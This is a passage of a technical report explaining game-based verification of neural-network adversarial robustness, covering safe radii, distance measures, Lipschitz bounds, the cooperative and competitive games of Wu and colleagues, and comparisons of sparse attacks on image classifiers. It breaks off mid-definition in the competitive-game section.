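# Two-player games for verifying the adversarial robustness of neural networks: cooperative and competitive forms

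## Adversarial examples, safe radii and the basics of turn-based games

An adversarial example is an input that is close to one a neural network classifies correctly, but that the network assigns to a different class. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that a change a person can hardly see could make an image classifier fail. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different images.

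Verifying a network's adversarial robustness at an input means proving that no adversarial example exists within some distance of that input. One approach treats the search for the nearest adversarial example as a turn-based game between two players. Player I picks a part of the input, and Player II changes something within that part. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) defined two forms of this game. In the cooperative form, both players look for the nearest adversarial example, while in the competitive form, Player I tries to prevent Player II from reaching one.

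### Confidence, margin and misclassification

A classifier takes a list of numbers and assigns a confidence to each class. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A colour image has three numbers per pixel, so Wu and colleagues refer to the "dimensions" of an input rather than its pixels. They also scale the confidences to behave like probabilities. The network's answer is the class with the highest confidence, and the margin is that confidence minus the second-highest confidence. If a network classifies an image of a traffic sign with confidences of 0.70 for "speed limit 70", 0.20 for "speed limit 30" and 0.10 for "stop", the margin is 0.50.

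After a small change to the image, the network still classifies it as "speed limit 70", the original class, as long as that class's margin is above zero. At zero, the class ties with another, and below zero, another class scores higher. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) defines a network as robust around an input exactly when the smallest margin over all inputs within the chosen distance is positive. It uses the network's raw outputs instead of probabilities, which changes the size of the margin but never its sign.

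An untargeted attack succeeds if the network outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack needs a particular wrong class, such as "stop" for a speed limit sign. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the nearest untargeted adversarial example is the nearest of the targeted ones. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner point this out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), and add that in practice untargeted attacks are faster but often less accurate than running one targeted attack per class.

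Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, add the condition that a human must still give the changed input the original label. Nobody knows how to write that condition into a program, so verifiers assume that an input very close to the original should have the same label. This assumption fails at large distances. With enough changes, a handwritten 4 becomes a real 9, and a network that answers "9" is correct. This is one reason to set a budget, d, the largest distance from the original input that a search will consider.

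### Four ways to measure a change

Closeness has to be measured as a number. Researchers mostly use four distances, and the same change can be large under one and tiny under another. For example, one change to a grey image might brighten one pixel by 0.3 and darken another by 0.4, while a second change to the same original image might shift 100 pixels by 0.05 each.

| Distance | How to compute it | Two pixels, by 0.3 and 0.4 | 100 pixels, by 0.05 each |
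|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | add up the sizes of all changes | 0.7 | 5 |
| L2 | square the changes, add them, take the square root | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L∞ | take the largest single change | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| L0 | count the changed numbers | 2 | 100 |

In L2, the ordinary straight-line distance, the two changes are equally large. In L∞ the spread-out change is eight times smaller than the two-pixel change, and in L0 it is fifty times larger. Which adversarial example is "nearest" therefore depends on the distance used, and a safe radius means little unless that distance is specified. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these distances matches human perception perfectly.

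Unlike the other three distances, L0 does not double when every change is doubled, because it counts how many pixels change, not by how much. It does satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, since changing two pixels and then three more changes at most five. Huang and colleagues mistakenly write that L0 violates this rule. Wu and colleagues use L0 to compare their method with existing attacks, but their guarantees do not cover it.

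### The maximum safe radius and its two bounds

The maximum safe radius of a network at an input is the distance from that input to the nearest adversarial example. The network gives every input closer than that the same class as the original. The targeted radius is the distance to the nearest adversarial example in the target class, and the untargeted radius is the smallest of the targeted ones. Ties between classes need a convention. Troxell and colleagues count a tie as a failure, which ensures that a nearest adversarial example exists if there are any at all. If none exists within the budget d, the radius is larger than d, and Wu and colleagues record it as a number just above d. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) calls the maximum safe radius the "robust radius" and a proven lower bound on it the "certified radius".

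Suppose an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 2. The maximum safe radius is then at most 2, which anyone can confirm by running the network on the example. The attack may have missed a closer adversarial example, at 1.9 or 0.1, so the one it found gives only an upper bound on the radius.

A lower bound is a much stronger claim. A radius of at least 0.5 means that every input nearer than 0.5 keeps its class. There are infinitely many such inputs, so even a million successful tests leave most of them unchecked. Real images have a finite number of grey levels, but there are still far too many possible images to test. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, none of them fully black or white, and each pixel can stay as it is or move one level up or down. There are then 3 to the power 784 possible images, a number with 375 digits. Kwiatkowska notes in *Safety Verification for Deep Neural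 Networks with Provable Guarantees* that heuristic search can find adversarial examples but cannot rule them out. In practice, according to Troxell and colleagues, attacks often expose non-robust cases quickly, and the hard cases are the robust ones, where a verifier has to prove that no adversarial example exists.

### From one test to infinitely many inputs

A proof about infinitely many inputs needs some limit on how fast the network's output can change. The Lipschitz constant supplies one. A number L is a Lipschitz constant of a function f if, for any two inputs x and x′,

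|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L · (distance from x to x′).

A simple example is a network that takes one number x between 0 and 1 and assigns it to class A or B. Its confidence is 1 − x in A and x in B, so it answers A below 0.5 and B above. At x = 0.2 the confidences are 0.8 and 0.2, and the margin between them is 0.6. Both confidences have Lipschitz constant 1, so a step of length r can lower A's confidence by at most r and raise B's by at most r. The margin therefore shrinks by at most 2r and cannot reach zero before r = 0.6 / 2 = 0.3. One evaluation of the network is thus enough to establish that it classifies every input below 0.5 as A. In general, one divides the margin by the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the chosen class and its rival, using the largest such sum if there are several rivals.

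The bound is exact in this example because the class changes at 0.5, but it is rarely this tight. Suppose instead that the confidence in A is 0.8 up to x = 0.45, falls linearly to 0.2 at x = 0.55, and stays there, while the confidence in B is one minus the confidence in A. The class still changes at 0.5, so the true distance from x = 0.2 is still 0.3. But the confidence now drops by 0.6 over a distance of 0.1, so the Lipschitz constant is 6 and the bound is 0.6 / 12 = 0.05, a sixth of the true distance. The bound is loose because the Lipschitz constant depends on the steepest slope anywhere, even if that slope is far from the input.

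Too large a constant only weakens the bound, but too small a constant makes it false. Using 0.5 instead of 1 in the first network, for example, would give a supposedly safe radius of 0.6, which includes inputs that the network puts in class B. Wu and colleagues point to proofs that most common layer types have Lipschitz constants, so some valid constant exists for most networks, but finding a small one is hard. A crude method multiplies the norms (a measure of size) of the weight matrices in all the layers. For a network that predicts power flows in an electricity grid, *LEVIS* (2024) reports that the crude constant gave safe radii of 4.52 in L∞, 4.80 in L1 and 12.88 in L2, whereas solving the exact optimisation problem gave 16.24, 47.28 and 28.12.

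### Sound, exact, incomplete and anytime

A verifier asked whether a network assigns the same class throughout a region can answer "true", "false" or "unknown". Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the verifier answers "true", and complete if it answers "true" whenever the property holds. Neither property is enough on its own. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but gives no information about the network. Szász and colleagues observe that a program that runs an attack and answers "true" when the attack fails is complete, because no attack can find an adversarial example where none exists. Such a program is still unsafe to rely on, since an attack can also miss an adversarial example that does exist.

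An exact verifier is sound and settles every query given enough time. That time may be very long for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. Computing the exact maximum safe radius of such networks is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases. An incomplete verifier may answer "unknown", which leaves the query unsettled, but if it is sound, its "true" is as reliable as an exact verifier's. Most sound verifiers return a lower bound that falls short of the maximum safe radius, as *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes.

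Soundness also depends on how the network's arithmetic is modelled. A proof usually treats the network as a mathematical function, but computers round their numbers. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour accordingly, and these networks misled every verifier tested.

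An anytime method keeps a lower and an upper bound on the radius and improves them as it runs. The bounds are valid whenever it is stopped. The game-based verifier of Wu and colleagues is an anytime method. For one image of a handwritten 4, they report that after a few rounds the nearest adversarial example found was at L2 distance 2.84, while the region proved safe had a radius of 0.012. A change of 0.012 is equivalent to one pixel moving by about three of its 255 grey steps. The true radius could be anywhere between these bounds, and the upper bound is more than 200 times the lower, so valid bounds can still be too far apart to be of much use.

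### Turn-based games

In a turn-based game, each state belongs to one player, who chooses a move that leads to the next state. In *Games on Graphs* (2024), the players move a token along the edges of a graph, and the token's position determines whose turn it is. The rules of the games in this report involve no chance, and the players have perfect information (each sees every earlier move before choosing), as in chess but not poker.

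A player's strategy specifies a move for every sequence of moves that could have come before. Together, the two players' strategies determine a single play of the game. Each play ends in a number, called the payoff, rather than in a win, loss or draw as in chess. Each player wants the payoff to be either small or large. The value of the game is the payoff when both players choose as well as they can for their own aims.

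Suppose Player I moves first and goes left or right. Player II sees the move and replies, which ends the game. Player II can choose a payoff of 1 or 6 after "left", and 3 or 4 after "right". Player I has two strategies. Player II has four, since each strategy must contain a reply to "left" and a reply to "right".

Backward induction finds the game's value by working back from the end. We first work out what the last player to move would do in each state, assign the resulting number to that state, and then treat the state as an end of the game. We repeat this one move earlier each time until the opening state has a number, which is the value.

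Suppose both players want a small payoff. Player II picks 1 after "left" and 3 after "right", so those states are worth 1 and 3. Player I therefore goes left, and the value of the game is 1, the smallest payoff in the tree.

Now suppose Player I wants a large payoff while Player II still wants a small one. Player II's states are still worth 1 and 3, but Player I now goes right, so the value is 3. Player I cannot get the 6 on the left, because Player II would answer "left" with 1, and does not get the 4 either. The value is now the larger of the two minima rather than the smaller, so turning Player I from a partner into an opponent can raise the value of this game but cannot lower it.

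## The players, their moves and the payoff

Each player moved once in the game of "left" and "right", but in the game of Wu and colleagues the players take turns repeatedly. The position they act on is the input, usually an image.

The original image, target class, distance (such as L1 or L2), budget d and grid step τ stay fixed during play. So does the division of the image's dimensions into features, which are disjoint groups that together contain every dimension. If a pixel belonged to no feature, neither player could change it, and a search that found no adversarial example would not rule out one that changes that pixel.

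In each turn, Player I picks a feature of the current image. Player II then makes an atomic manipulation within that feature, which means moving one of its dimensions up or down by τ. The new image goes back to Player I for the next turn. The game state is therefore an image when Player I moves, and an image together with the chosen feature when Player II moves.

Wu and colleagues' formula also lets Player II change several dimensions of the feature in one move, each by τ. Changing one dimension at a time can reach all the same images but takes more moves.

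### Three turns on a four-pixel image

Suppose a grey image has four pixels, all at 0.5. Pixels 1 and 2 form the top row, pixels 3 and 4 form the bottom row, and each row is a feature. The grid step is 0.1, the distance is L1 and the budget is 0.6. A toy network puts the image in class A with a margin of 0.18, and class B is the target. Brightening pixel 1 by one step lowers A's margin by 0.08. Brightening pixel 2 or pixel 3 by one step lowers it by 0.04, and brightening pixel 4 has no effect. Darkening a pixel has the opposite effect.

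| Turn | Player I picks | Player II's move | Image afterwards | Margin of A | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | – | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1 | top row | pixel 1 up | 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 2 | bottom row | pixel 3 up | 0.6, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| 3 | top row | pixel 1 up | 0.7, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 | −0.02 | 0.3 |

After the third turn, the network classifies the image as B, and the play ends with a payoff of 0.3, the distance between the last image and the original. The payoff would be 0.22 if distance were measured in L2 and 0.2 in L∞. The order of the moves does not affect the payoff, since brightening pixel 1 twice and then pixel 3 produces the same image.

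Even this toy game has 3,843 states. The grid has 1,281 images within the budget, and each gives one state for Player I and two for Player II, one per feature. Wu and colleagues count two states per image, overlooking that Player II has a separate state for each feature. Their conclusion that the game grows exponentially with the number of dimensions still holds, because an image never has more features than dimensions.

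### How a play ends

A play ends after a move by Player II if the network puts the new image in the target class, or if the image is now farther from the original than the budget allows. Write α for the original image, α′ for the current one, N(α′) for the class the network gives it and c for the target. The play stops as soon as

N(α′) = c or ‖α′ − α‖ > d,

and the payoff is ‖α′ − α‖, the distance between the two images. If the network puts the image in some third class, a targeted game simply continues. An untargeted game would stop there.

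Wu and colleagues call the payoff a "reward", which is a little confusing because Player II always tries to make it small. They also allow strategies that pick moves at random, and the payoff is then an average. But they state that Player I can do just as well with a deterministic and memoryless strategy, which picks the same feature every time the same image comes up.

The payoff formula can give different payoffs to two attacks that exceed the budget, even though neither found an adversarial example within it. If the four-pixel game used L2, one failed attack might stop at a distance of 0.64 and another at 0.66, and a Player I who wants a large payoff would prefer the second. In the optimisation problem that the game is supposed to solve, every failure has the same value, just above d. Using that value as the payoff of every failed attack removes the difference.

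### Plays that never end

A play can continue for ever without meeting either ending condition. For example, Player II can brighten pixel 4 by one step, darken it again, and keep repeating this. The distance then alternates between 0.1 and 0, and the network outputs A every time. Wu and colleagues claim that every infinite play reaches a point where it can stop, because the fixed grid step prevents Player II from making smaller and smaller changes. The fixed step does prevent that, but not this repetition.

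The definition assigns no payoff to such a play. It defines the value of an unfinished state in terms of the next state. Here the value of the original image is defined as equal to that of the brightened image, and vice versa, so any number satisfies both equations.

Two cooperating players can avoid an endless play whenever an adversarial example exists within the budget, since they can move directly to it. A hostile Player I, however, can force one. Suppose each of the four pixels is its own feature and Player I picks pixel 4 on every turn. That pixel starts at 0.5 and must stay between 0 and 1, so it can change by at most 0.5, which is less than the budget of 0.6. Changing it doesn't affect the class either, so the play never ends, whatever Player II does.

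The natural fix is to give every endless play the value "beyond budget", since it never produces an adversarial example. Player II then gains nothing by stalling. This matches the optimisation problem, where Wu and colleagues give that value to a feature in which no adversarial example is within reach. A high enough cap on the number of moves would also work. In the four-pixel game, six moves are enough to reach any image within the budget.

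### Whom the players stand for

The verifier is the algorithm that solves the game. It computes the moves of both players and is not a player itself.

Huang and colleagues note in their survey that Player II is an attacker in both forms and only Player I's aim changes. In the cooperative form, Player I is also an attacker, and the two players together act as a single attacker who can change any pixel. A high value is good for the network's owner.

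In the competitive form, Player I is a defender who can only decide where in the image the attacker may act. The defender cannot retrain the network, undo a change or reject a suspicious image. Real attackers seldom face such a defender. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign, for example, chooses the spot freely. The defender is best understood as a way to measure how much damage an attacker could do when confined to an unfavourable part of the image.

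Other games about adversarial examples have different players and payoffs. Researchers often write adversarial training, in which a network learns from perturbed images, as a min-max problem: one player adjusts the network's weights to reduce its error, and the other perturbs the training images to increase it. In another kind of game, a defender draws a classifier at random from several, and the attacker chooses a perturbation without knowing which classifier will receive it. The payoff is typically the probability of an error. In Wu and colleagues' game, the network is fixed, there is a single input, both players have full information, and the payoff is a distance.

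### The earlier game and its third kind of player

*Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) introduced the game that Wu and colleagues later adapted. The method is "black-box", meaning that it runs the network without using its weights. Player I again picks a part of the image and Player II changes pixels there. But here Player I always wants a nearby adversarial example, while Player II can be a cooperator, an adversary or "nature", which moves at random.

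Wu and colleagues thus moved the hostile role from Player II to Player I. This has a practical advantage because Player II changes the pixels. In the earlier game, if Player I keeps picking the same feature of the image, stalling is a good defence for a hostile Player II, who can brighten and darken a pixel without end. Wicker and colleagues nevertheless make the same claim that every infinite play can stop at some point. In the later game, Player II always wants to reach an adversarial example, so only Player I's choice of feature can delay the play.

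Wicker and colleagues also use a different payoff, one divided by the distance, so a closer adversarial example earns a larger reward. Without chance, this only reverses the order of the outcomes. With a random player, it can change which strategy is best. Suppose one strategy always leads to distance 2, while another leads to distance 1 or 4 with equal probability. The second has the larger average distance, 2.5 against 2, but also the larger average reward, 0.625 against 0.5. Player I, who is supposedly trying to keep the distance small, would therefore choose the second strategy.

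Wu and colleagues say that they do not consider the nature player, but give no reason. A likely reason is that its value would not help answer either of their questions. According to Wicker and colleagues, the distance with a random Player II lies between the distances with a cooperator and with an adversary. It is an average that depends on the probabilities chosen for the random moves, and it gives little information about the nearest adversarial example. The later paper by Wu and colleagues still uses random moves in its tree search, to play unfinished games to the end.

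In their experiments, Wicker and colleagues made Player II a cooperator, and each move set one pixel's values to the lowest or highest possible level. They tested a network that had won a competition for recognising traffic lights in dashboard-camera images. On 1,000 images, the method changed the network's answer by altering an average of 4.85 of the 37,632 dimensions, and took about 0.3 seconds per image. It also changed the answer to "green" for all 500 of these images that were not already in that class, altering an average of 3.23 dimensions.

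Those figures show how easily that network failed, but they are only upper bounds on the safe radius. On 1,000 handwritten digits, the method changed an average of 14.1 dimensions with a limit of one minute per image, while Carlini and Wagner's attack changed an average of 8.5. If the two networks and sets of images were comparable, many digits must therefore have had closer adversarial examples than the game found.

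### Saliency maps, SIFT keypoints and superpixels

The game works with any division of the input into features. Huang notes in *Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* that equal blocks of pixels are sufficient. Wu and colleagues illustrate three methods of division that take account of the image or the network.

A saliency map shows how strongly each dimension affects the network's answer. For the four-pixel image, one could brighten each pixel in turn by one step and measure the drop in the margin, which is 0.08, 0.04, 0.04 and 0 for pixels 1 to 4. Grouping pixels by these drops would put pixel 1 in one feature, pixels 2 and 3 in another, and pixel 4 in a third. Wu and colleagues call this a grey-box method because it needs some information from the network. These features may not match what a person sees in the image. Wu (2020) reports in *Robustness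 Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* that some well-trained networks treated background pixels as more important than the object at the centre.

SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) is an older computer-vision algorithm that finds distinctive points in an image, called keypoints, without using the network. As Wicker and colleagues explain, it blurs the image by different amounts and looks for spots that are brighter or darker than everything around them, both in the image and at neighbouring levels of blur. It then halves the image's resolution and repeats the search to find both small and large details. Each keypoint has a position, a size and a response strength, which reflects how persistently the spot appears across scales. Because the search covers many scales, SIFT tends to find the same keypoints in an enlarged, shifted or rotated copy of the image.

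Keypoints alone do not cover an image. A clear sky may contain none, so its pixels would belong to no feature. Wicker and colleagues solve this by surrounding each keypoint with a bell-shaped probability distribution as wide as the keypoint's size. For a keypoint of size 2, a pixel two places to the side has 61% of the central pixel's probability, and a pixel six places away has about 1%. Every pixel therefore has some chance of being selected. When the search plays a game out at random, Player I picks keypoints in proportion to their response strength, so a keypoint of strength 3 comes up three times as often as one of strength 1. These distributions overlap, but Wu and colleagues need disjoint features, so they compute a partition from the keypoints. One simple way would be to assign each pixel to the keypoint whose distribution is highest there.

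Superpixels are patches of adjoining pixels with similar colours. On a traffic sign, a white arrow might form one patch and part of the blue background another. Like SIFT, superpixel segmentation uses only the image, but its patches are disjoint and cover the whole image from the start.

The same idea extends beyond still images. Wicker and colleagues suggest that any sensible grouping of a network's inputs can replace keypoints. Wu applies the game to video. Player I picks an optical flow, which maps how each point moves between two frames, and Player II modifies that flow.

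The way the image is divided into features can affect the game's value when Player I is hostile, because Player I can defend only through its choice of feature. In the four-pixel image, pixel 4 is harmless on its own, but the bottom-row feature also contains pixel 3, and raising pixel 3 by five steps is enough to make the network classify the image as B. A cooperative Player I can always pick the feature that contains the pixel Player II wants to change, so the division doesn't affect the value, although it may affect how quickly a search finds that value.

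## The cooperative game: both players seek the nearest adversarial example

Wu and colleagues prove that the value of the cooperative game, in which both players want a small payoff, is the smallest distance from the original image to an adversarial example on the grid. The grid consists of all images within the budget d whose every dimension differs from the original by a whole number of steps τ. In the notation of the stopping rule,

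value = min { ‖α′ − α‖ : α′ is on the grid and N(α′) = c }.

If the grid contains no such image, the value is just above d.

In the four-pixel example, the margin is 0.18, the step is 0.1 and distances are measured in L1. Two steps lower the margin by at most 0.16, which is not enough. Three steps can be enough, so the value is 0.3, and the three-turn play shown earlier was optimal.

### Why the value is the smallest distance on the grid

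The game's value is at most the distance to the nearest adversarial example on the grid, because the players can reach every such example. To reach one, Player I picks a feature with a dimension that still needs a step, Player II makes that step, and they repeat until no dimension needs another step.

Wu and colleagues say only that every grid image can be reached by some play, but a play can stop early, so the argument needs one more step. If Player II only moves dimensions towards their final values, no dimension is ever farther from its original value than it will be at the end. The distance to the original image therefore never exceeds the final distance, and the play cannot go over budget on the way. It may stop at a different adversarial example, but that example is no farther from the original, so the payoff is no larger.

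The value cannot be smaller than the smallest distance either. Every play starts on the grid, and every move changes one dimension by one step, so the image stays on the grid. A play that ends within the budget must therefore end at an adversarial example on the grid, and its payoff is the distance to that example. All other plays leave the budget or go on forever, and count as "beyond budget". Wicker and colleagues had already shown for the earlier game that no adversarial example on the grid is closer than the one optimal play finds.

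Pixels that are nearly black or white are an exception. If a step would take a value below 0 or above 1, Wu and colleagues' algorithm uses 0 or 1 instead. With a step of 0.1, a pixel at 0.95 brightens only to 1, a change of 0.05. If the resulting image is adversarial, the game has a payoff of 0.05 for an image that is not on the grid. The theorem holds if the game forbids such moves, or if the grid includes the extra images that the players can reach this way.

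### One agent looking for the nearest goal

Two players with the same aim and full information can do no more than a single agent could do alone. In the four-pixel image, a single agent can brighten or darken any of the four pixels, so it has eight possible moves. If the two rows are the features, Player I has two choices and Player II then has four, which again makes eight moves. If each pixel is its own feature, Player I has four choices and Player II then has two. The players can reach the same images at the same distances in every case, so the value is the same.

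This also follows from the formula. The players minimise over features and then over changes within the chosen feature, which is equivalent to minimising once over all combinations of the two. If Player I maximised instead, the two steps could not be merged into a single minimisation.

In L1, the cooperative game is a shortest-path problem. Images are points, each atomic manipulation is an edge of length τ, and the game's value is the length of the shortest path from the original image to an adversarial example. In L2 and L∞, the step lengths do not add up to the distance, so the agent looks for the adversarial example nearest to the original, regardless of the length of the path to it.

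The choice of features can still make the search faster or slower, although the value is 0.3 in each of the following cases. Suppose both players move at random, with every option equally likely. If the rows are the features, the first three turns lead to an adversarial example with a probability of 1.4%. If pixel 1 is one feature, pixels 2 and 3 another, and pixel 4 a third, the probability rises to 1.9%, because the players change the influential pixel 1 more often. If pixel 4 is one feature and the other three pixels share another, it falls to 0.4%, because half of the moves go to pixel 4, which has no effect.

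### Why the players have to optimise together

Wu and colleagues define the game's value through an "optimal strategy profile", a pair of strategies that optimises both players' objectives. If "optimal" meant only that each strategy is a best response to the other, the value could be wrong.

Suppose feature A contains an adversarial example at distance 3 and feature B contains one at distance 2. Player II plans to go straight to the adversarial example if Player I picks A, but to exceed the budget if Player I picks B. Player I picks A, so the payoff is 3. Player I would do worse by switching to B, and Player II gains nothing from a better plan for B because Player I never picks it. Neither player can improve the payoff alone, so this pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

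Backward induction avoids this outcome because it requires Player II to choose well in every state, including those that play never reaches. Player II then goes to distance 2 in B and distance 3 in A, so Player I picks B and the value is 2.

The consequences are worse if A contains no adversarial example. Player I might still pick A on every turn, since Player II would waste any turn in B. This is also an equilibrium, with payoff "beyond budget". A verifier that reported this payoff as the value would call the image safe even though an adversarial example exists at distance 2.

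Such equilibria can exist because the cooperative game is not zero-sum, as Wu and colleagues remark. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and all equilibria have the same value. In the cooperative game, "optimal" has to mean the best payoff over all pairs of strategies. Wicker and colleagues' formula explicitly optimises over both players' strategies. Wu and colleagues' tree search also searches for this payoff in practice, since it keeps the nearest image found so far at both players' turns.

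### What the value guarantees

If the value is 2, no grid image closer than 2 is in the target class. This holds however an attacker searches, whether or not they know the network's weights, and whether they change one pixel, one feature or the whole image. If the grid step is small enough, the guarantee extends to the images between the grid points, with a known error. The error matters even in the four-pixel example, where the value on the grid is 0.3 but brightening pixel 1 by 0.225 is enough to reach a tie if the margin falls evenly between steps.

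The guarantee applies to one network, one image, one distance and, unless the game is untargeted, one target class. Changes that a person barely notices can fall outside the radius. For example, shifting an image sideways by one pixel may change hundreds of pixel values by large amounts.

All of this requires the exact value or a proven lower bound on it, not just the upper bound that an attack provides.

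### How the game performed as an attack

Wu and colleagues compared their software, DeepGame, with five other tools for finding adversarial examples. They used two standard image collections, MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Their networks correctly classified 99.36% of the MNIST test images and 78.30% of the CIFAR-10 test images. The comparison used the correctly classified images among the first 1,000 test images of each collection, with a time limit of ten minutes. They measured distance with L0, the number of pixels changed.

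| Tool | MNIST: pixels changed | MNIST: seconds | CIFAR-10: pixels changed | CIFAR-10: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.11 | 4.06 | 2.86 | 5.12 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 7.07 | 17.06 | 3.52 | 15.61 |
| L0-TRE | 10.85 | 0.17 | 2.62 | 0.25 |
| DLV | 13.02 | 180.79 | 3.52 | 157.72 |
| SafeCV | 27.96 | 12.37 | 9.19 | 26.31 |
| JSMA | 33.86 | 3.16 | 19.61 | 0.79 |

All figures are averages per image. DeepGame changed the fewest pixels on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, L0-TRE changed slightly fewer pixels than DeepGame and was about twenty times faster.

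These runs did not prove anything about safety. DeepGame used inadmissible A* search, which overestimates the distance to an adversarial example to reach promising images sooner, but no longer guarantees that the example it finds is the nearest. The grid step was 1, the full range of a pixel value, so each move turned a value fully on or off. That suits L0, which ignores the size of a change, but it leaves intermediate values unexplored.

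The comparison also has weaknesses. The averages include only the adversarial examples that each tool produced, and Wu and colleagues do not report how often each tool failed. A tool that fails on difficult images can therefore have a lower average than one that succeeds on them. DeepGame could change up to 30 pixels, while L0-TRE could change up to 100. Carlini and Wagner's attack ran for at most 100 iterations, and a longer run might have found closer examples. Wicker and colleagues, who developed SafeCV, had reported an average of 14.1 changed dimensions on MNIST, about half the 27.96 here. The network and settings evidently affect the averages a great deal, so DeepGame's lead of about one pixel over Carlini and Wagner's attack is weak evidence that it is the better attack.

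### One pixel on a traffic light

The clearest failures came from the traffic-light network that Wicker and colleagues had tested with the earlier game. The network had won a competition held by Nexar, a company that collects dashboard-camera images, with an accuracy above 90%. Each move in that experiment changed one whole pixel, which has three colour values. The average of 4.85 changed dimensions is therefore roughly one or two pixels, and the average of 3.23 for the target "green" is about one. The search for "green" took 0.21 seconds per image.

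In one example, changing a single pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 90% confidence. In two others, changing one pixel made it classify a green light as red, with confidences of 56% and 76%. Wicker and colleagues' search came with no guarantee, but its upper bound of one pixel is the exact safe radius for these three images, because no adversarial example can change fewer than one pixel.

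Wicker and colleagues also tested whether such examples still work in the physical world. They photographed traffic lights in Oxford, changed the images until the object-detection network YOLO misclassified them, and printed one. YOLO still misclassified the print when they photographed it from several angles and distances, mistaking the traffic lights for ovens, microwaves or television screens. Because they printed only one example, the test shows that an adversarial example can still work after a change of angle, but not how often that happens.

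### Sparse attacks in 2025 and 2026

Attacks that change few pixels have developed a lot since DeepGame's results in 2018. Among them, *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) is the closest in aim to the cooperative game, because it is designed to minimise the number of changed values. Finding the true minimum is NP-hard, and the count gives an optimiser no slope to follow because it jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a value changes. *σ-zero* therefore approximates the count with the sum of x² / (x² + σ) over all changes x, where σ is 0.001. A change of 0.5 then counts as 0.996, and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The attack follows the slope of this sum and of the margin, and resets very small changes to zero. On 18 networks, Cinà and colleagues report smaller changes and higher success rates than those of competing attacks.

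Most recent evaluations instead fix the number of pixels an attack may change and measure how many images the network still classifies correctly. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) introduced sparse-AutoAttack for this purpose. It combines three attacks, each run for 10,000 iterations. Two follow the network's gradient, the direction in which small changes have the most effect, and the third, Sparse-RS, changes pixels at random. An image counts as broken if any of the three succeeds.

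*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares sparse-AutoAttack with a new single attack, GRS. GRS starts with a fixed number of randomly changed pixels and repeatedly swaps some of them for others. It uses the gradient to choose which swaps to try, but keeps a swap only if it actually lowers the margin. The table shows the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly both before and after each attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

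| Network and number of pixels | sparse-AutoAttack | GRS | σ-zero | GreedyPixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 5 pixels | 5.7 | 6.0 | 26.7 | 61.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 10 pixels | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 36.8 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse attacks, 20 pixels | 61.3 | 58.0 | 85.8 | 83.3 |
| ImageNet, ordinary training, 50 pixels | 2.6 | 3.3 | 5.7 | 42.2 |
| ImageNet, trained against small L∞ changes, 50 pixels | 28.4 | 26.4 | 37.2 | 58.6 |

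ImageNet is a collection of larger photographs, and 50 pixels are about 0.1% of each image in this test. When limited to three pixels, sparse-AutoAttack failed to find adversarial examples for 20.6% of the CIFAR-10 images on the network with ordinary training. These figures are not directly comparable with DeepGame's average of 2.86 pixels, because the networks differ and the figures are survival rates, while DeepGame's is an average distance. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* does not test DeepGame. σ-zero does worse partly because it minimises the number of changed colour values, while the test counts changed pixels.

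GreedyPixel's poor results matter for the game because Wu and colleagues' saliency features also rank pixels by influence. GreedyPixel ranks the pixels only once, by their influence on the original image. Such rankings can be misleading when a move changes a pixel completely. On the CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, the correlation between the effect the gradient predicted for an added pixel and its actual effect was −0.09. On the same network, 17.5% of the images survived a five-pixel attack when GRS accepted every suggested swap, compared with 6.0% when it checked each swap's actual effect and kept only the improvements.

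*A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes an attack that can keep down the number of values, pixels or groups of pixels it changes. The groups resemble the game's features, and the attacker may use any of them, as in the cooperative game.

Even the strongest of these attacks miss some adversarial examples. Across all the CIFAR-10 tests, GRS succeeded in 455 cases where sparse-AutoAttack failed, and sparse-AutoAttack succeeded in 263 where GRS failed.

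## The competitive game: one player tries to keep the other from an adversarial example

In the competitive game, Player II still looks for the nearest adversarial example, but Player I picks features that keep it as far away as possible. In the four-pixel image with its two rows as the features, Player I can pick the bottom row on every turn, which raises the payoff, measured as L1 distance, from 0.3 to 0.5.

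Wu and colleagues designed this form of the game to compute feature robustness, which they present as a measure of how well individual features resist perturbation. They relate this measure to research on explaining a network's decisions.

### A definition that refers to itself

Their definition consists of two formulas, each of which uses the other. Write F(α) for the feature robustness of an image α, and G(λ, α) for its value once Player I has picked the feature λ. Then

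F(α) = max { G(λ, α) : λ is a feature },

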